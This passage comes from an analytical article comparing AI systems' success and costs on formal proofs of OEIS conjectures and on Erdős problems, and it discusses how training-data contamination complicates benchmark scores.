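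The two counts follow different rules, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. DeepMind's 44 results remained after people reviewed every statement, while nobody reviewed the statements behind the 147. For the review to account for the whole difference, 103 of the 147, or 70%, would have to be proofs about wrong statements. In the audit of Formal Conjectures, 14% of statements were wrong. Discarding every result that cost less than $5, which is Adamczewski's own rule of thumb, would still leave Claude Opus 4.8 with at least 76.

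Adamczewski argues that wrong statements are unlikely to favor one language model strongly over another, so they matter less when comparing the models he ran. But they make every model's score somewhat too high as a measure of how many real OEIS conjectures it can settle.

Newer models are an obvious alternative explanation for the gap. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026. GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Two or three months of progress might be enough to triple a score, since Tsoukalas and colleagues found that such agents are very sensitive to the model. Their simple agent solved nine Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and none with two weaker models. They also wrote that the advantage of their elaborate agent might shrink as language models improve.

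Another difference is that Adamczewski's models could run ordinary programs, while AlphaProof Nexus could not. Programs can search for counterexamples, and they can test a lemma numerically before the model spends an hour trying to prove it. Counterexamples alone don't explain the gap, because at least 67 of Claude Opus 4.8's results are proofs, more than AlphaProof Nexus's total of 44. It is unknown how much running programs helped with those proofs.

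Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations: running Gemini 3.1 Pro in Adamczewski's simple agent, and running Claude Opus 4.8 inside AlphaProof Nexus. Anyone with about $20,000 and access to Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily run the first, but Adamczewski did not include it in his test. Only DeepMind could run the second, because AlphaProof Nexus is not public.

The DeepAgent result is the best evidence for Adamczewski's reading because it compares agents with the same model and budget. But DeepAgent is only moderately elaborate. It lacks AlphaProof Nexus's shared store of rated sketches and its specialized prover, the parts that would be unnecessary according to the bitter lesson.

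A test from October 2026 had a different outcome. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, gave ten such problems to five systems and had thirty experts grade the answers, which were written in ordinary language. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, an agent built around that model, solved nine for $1,888. Ten problems is a small sample, and ProofCouncil spent 52 times as much, so its two extra successes may be due to the spending rather than the design. Still, they show that a more elaborate agent can be worth using when one query leaves most of the budget unspent.

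Better models and the ability to run programs probably explain most of the gap on the OEIS conjectures. Adamczewski's results show that these models did not need an evolutionary search to beat AlphaProof Nexus, though such a search might still help them.

### What a settled conjecture costs

The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled under the $50 cap cost $10 each on average, compared with $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $6 for GPT-5.5. The most expensive success of any model cost $47. DeepMind estimated that AlphaProof Nexus also averaged about $10, so Adamczewski describes the costs of the two systems as similar.

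These averages leave out the failures, which used most of the money. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures, which cost $17,250 if every failed run used its full $50. Its 147 successes cost about $1,470. The total is then about $18,720, or $127 for each settled conjecture. Here is the same calculation for all three models.

| Model | Cost per success, successes only | Failed runs | Cost per success, all runs |
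|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 | 345 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | $6 | about 364 | about $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $9 | about 384 | about $187 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is the cheapest model when failures are included, while GPT-5.5 is cheapest only if one leaves them out. The last column is an upper estimate, because a few runs may have stopped before spending $50.

A weak model can have a low average cost per success because it settles only the easiest conjectures. Its average will rise as it improves and begins to settle harder ones.

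DeepMind has not disclosed how much it spent running AlphaProof Nexus on the 448 conjectures the system failed to settle. If it spent more than about $11.50 on each, the system cost more per success than Claude Opus 4.8. It very likely spent more than that, because some successful searches cost up to $50 and the team could not know in advance which searches would fail. If the failed searches cost $50 each, the average cost per proof, including those failures, was about $519. The claim that the two systems cost about the same therefore holds only for the conjectures they settled.

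With Claude Opus 4.8, someone could buy an attempt at proving a particular OEIS conjecture for up to $50, with about a 30% chance of success if the conjecture resembled the 492. They therefore couldn't count on getting a proof for $10. They would also have to write and check the Lean statement, and these figures don't include that work.

### Problems chosen to be hard

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second test on 1 September, aiming to make measuring AI with Erdős problems more rigorous. Bloom chose its 68 problems so that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, whereas Gemini had chosen the OEIS conjectures partly because they looked provable.

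Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per problem, with a $300 cap. They used DeepAgent and the library of papers in case these helped newer models. Three of the models had also been run on the OEIS test, and all three did far better there.

| Model | OEIS Open Lite, $200 cap | FrontierMath Erdős, $300 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% to 41% | 0% |
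| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 3% |

At its success rate on the OEIS conjectures, Claude Fable 5 would have solved about 30 of the Erdős problems. The models, the proof language and the basic method were the same, so the difference in success rate must come mainly from the problems. Some of it may also come from Lean, because a proof of an Erdős problem is more likely to rely on published theorems that Mathlib lacks, and the model then has to prove those too.

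GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. It also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this because it cost $405. They had run the model before OpenAI published its prices, which were about twice what they had assumed. Attempting all 68 problems at $300 each would cost $20,400, or roughly $10,000 per solution. That is about 80 times the cost of an OEIS conjecture with Claude Opus 4.8, counting failures in both cases.

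Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two have this property. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the 16 different sums from 0 to 15. The largest of the first n powers of two is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

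Problem 1 is as easy to state as most OEIS conjectures and would be simple to write in Lean, so simple statements can't be the only reason so many OEIS conjectures were proved. Earlier attention matters too, since mathematicians had worked on problem 1 for decades and improved the bounds on both sides without settling it.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, which raised the number of solved problems from two to five. They spent more than $220,000 in total, or $44,000 per solved problem. Success again depended heavily on the problem. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, but 172 attempts on 56 other problems solved none of them.

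Despite those failures, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which contained more than 700 proofs. When the test began, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

### Newer models and published proofs

Epoch AI does not appear to have published OEIS Open scores for GPT-6 Astra or any newer model by early December 2026, so the 44% figure covers only models available in August. Given the results OpenAI's models achieved on much harder Erdős problems in October, current models would probably settle considerably more of the 492 conjectures.

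Scores for newer models will also be harder to interpret, because many of the proofs are now public. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a proof of an OEIS conjecture, a model may reproduce the proof from memory instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Cutting off internet access during the test does not prevent it, because the proof was already in the model's training text.

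This problem doesn't affect the August scores, because the training data of every model tested ended before DeepMind published its proofs in May. But Epoch AI reported in late October that the latest published training cutoff among the models it had tested on the Erdős problems was June 2026. A model with that cutoff could have seen DeepMind's OEIS proofs, though not the larger collection Epoch AI released in August.

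Adamczewski suggests excluding every conjecture settled before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. For a model trained on data from autumn 2026, this would leave at most 332 of the 492 conjectures, because his models settled 160.

The remaining set would be harder than the original, because the easiest conjectures would be gone. A new model that settled 100 of the 332 would score 30%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set, but it would be far stronger. Claude Opus 4.8 would score zero on the 332, since it failed to settle any of them. The smaller set can therefore be used to rank new models against one another, but not to measure how far they have advanced over the models whose results determined which conjectures to remove.

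Removing settled conjectures does not remove the methods used to settle them. A model trained on several proofs of Peter Bala's supercongruences can pair reciprocals so that extra powers of a prime appear, as those proofs do, and try this on the supercongruences that remain open. Mathematicians also learn methods from published proofs, so this is hardly cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's description of contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from copying a known solution to combining known techniques in a new way.

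Comparing proofs can help show where a result falls on this range. If a future model's proof about A051293 used the same lemmas in the same order as either of the two machine-found proofs, the model would probably be recalling that proof.
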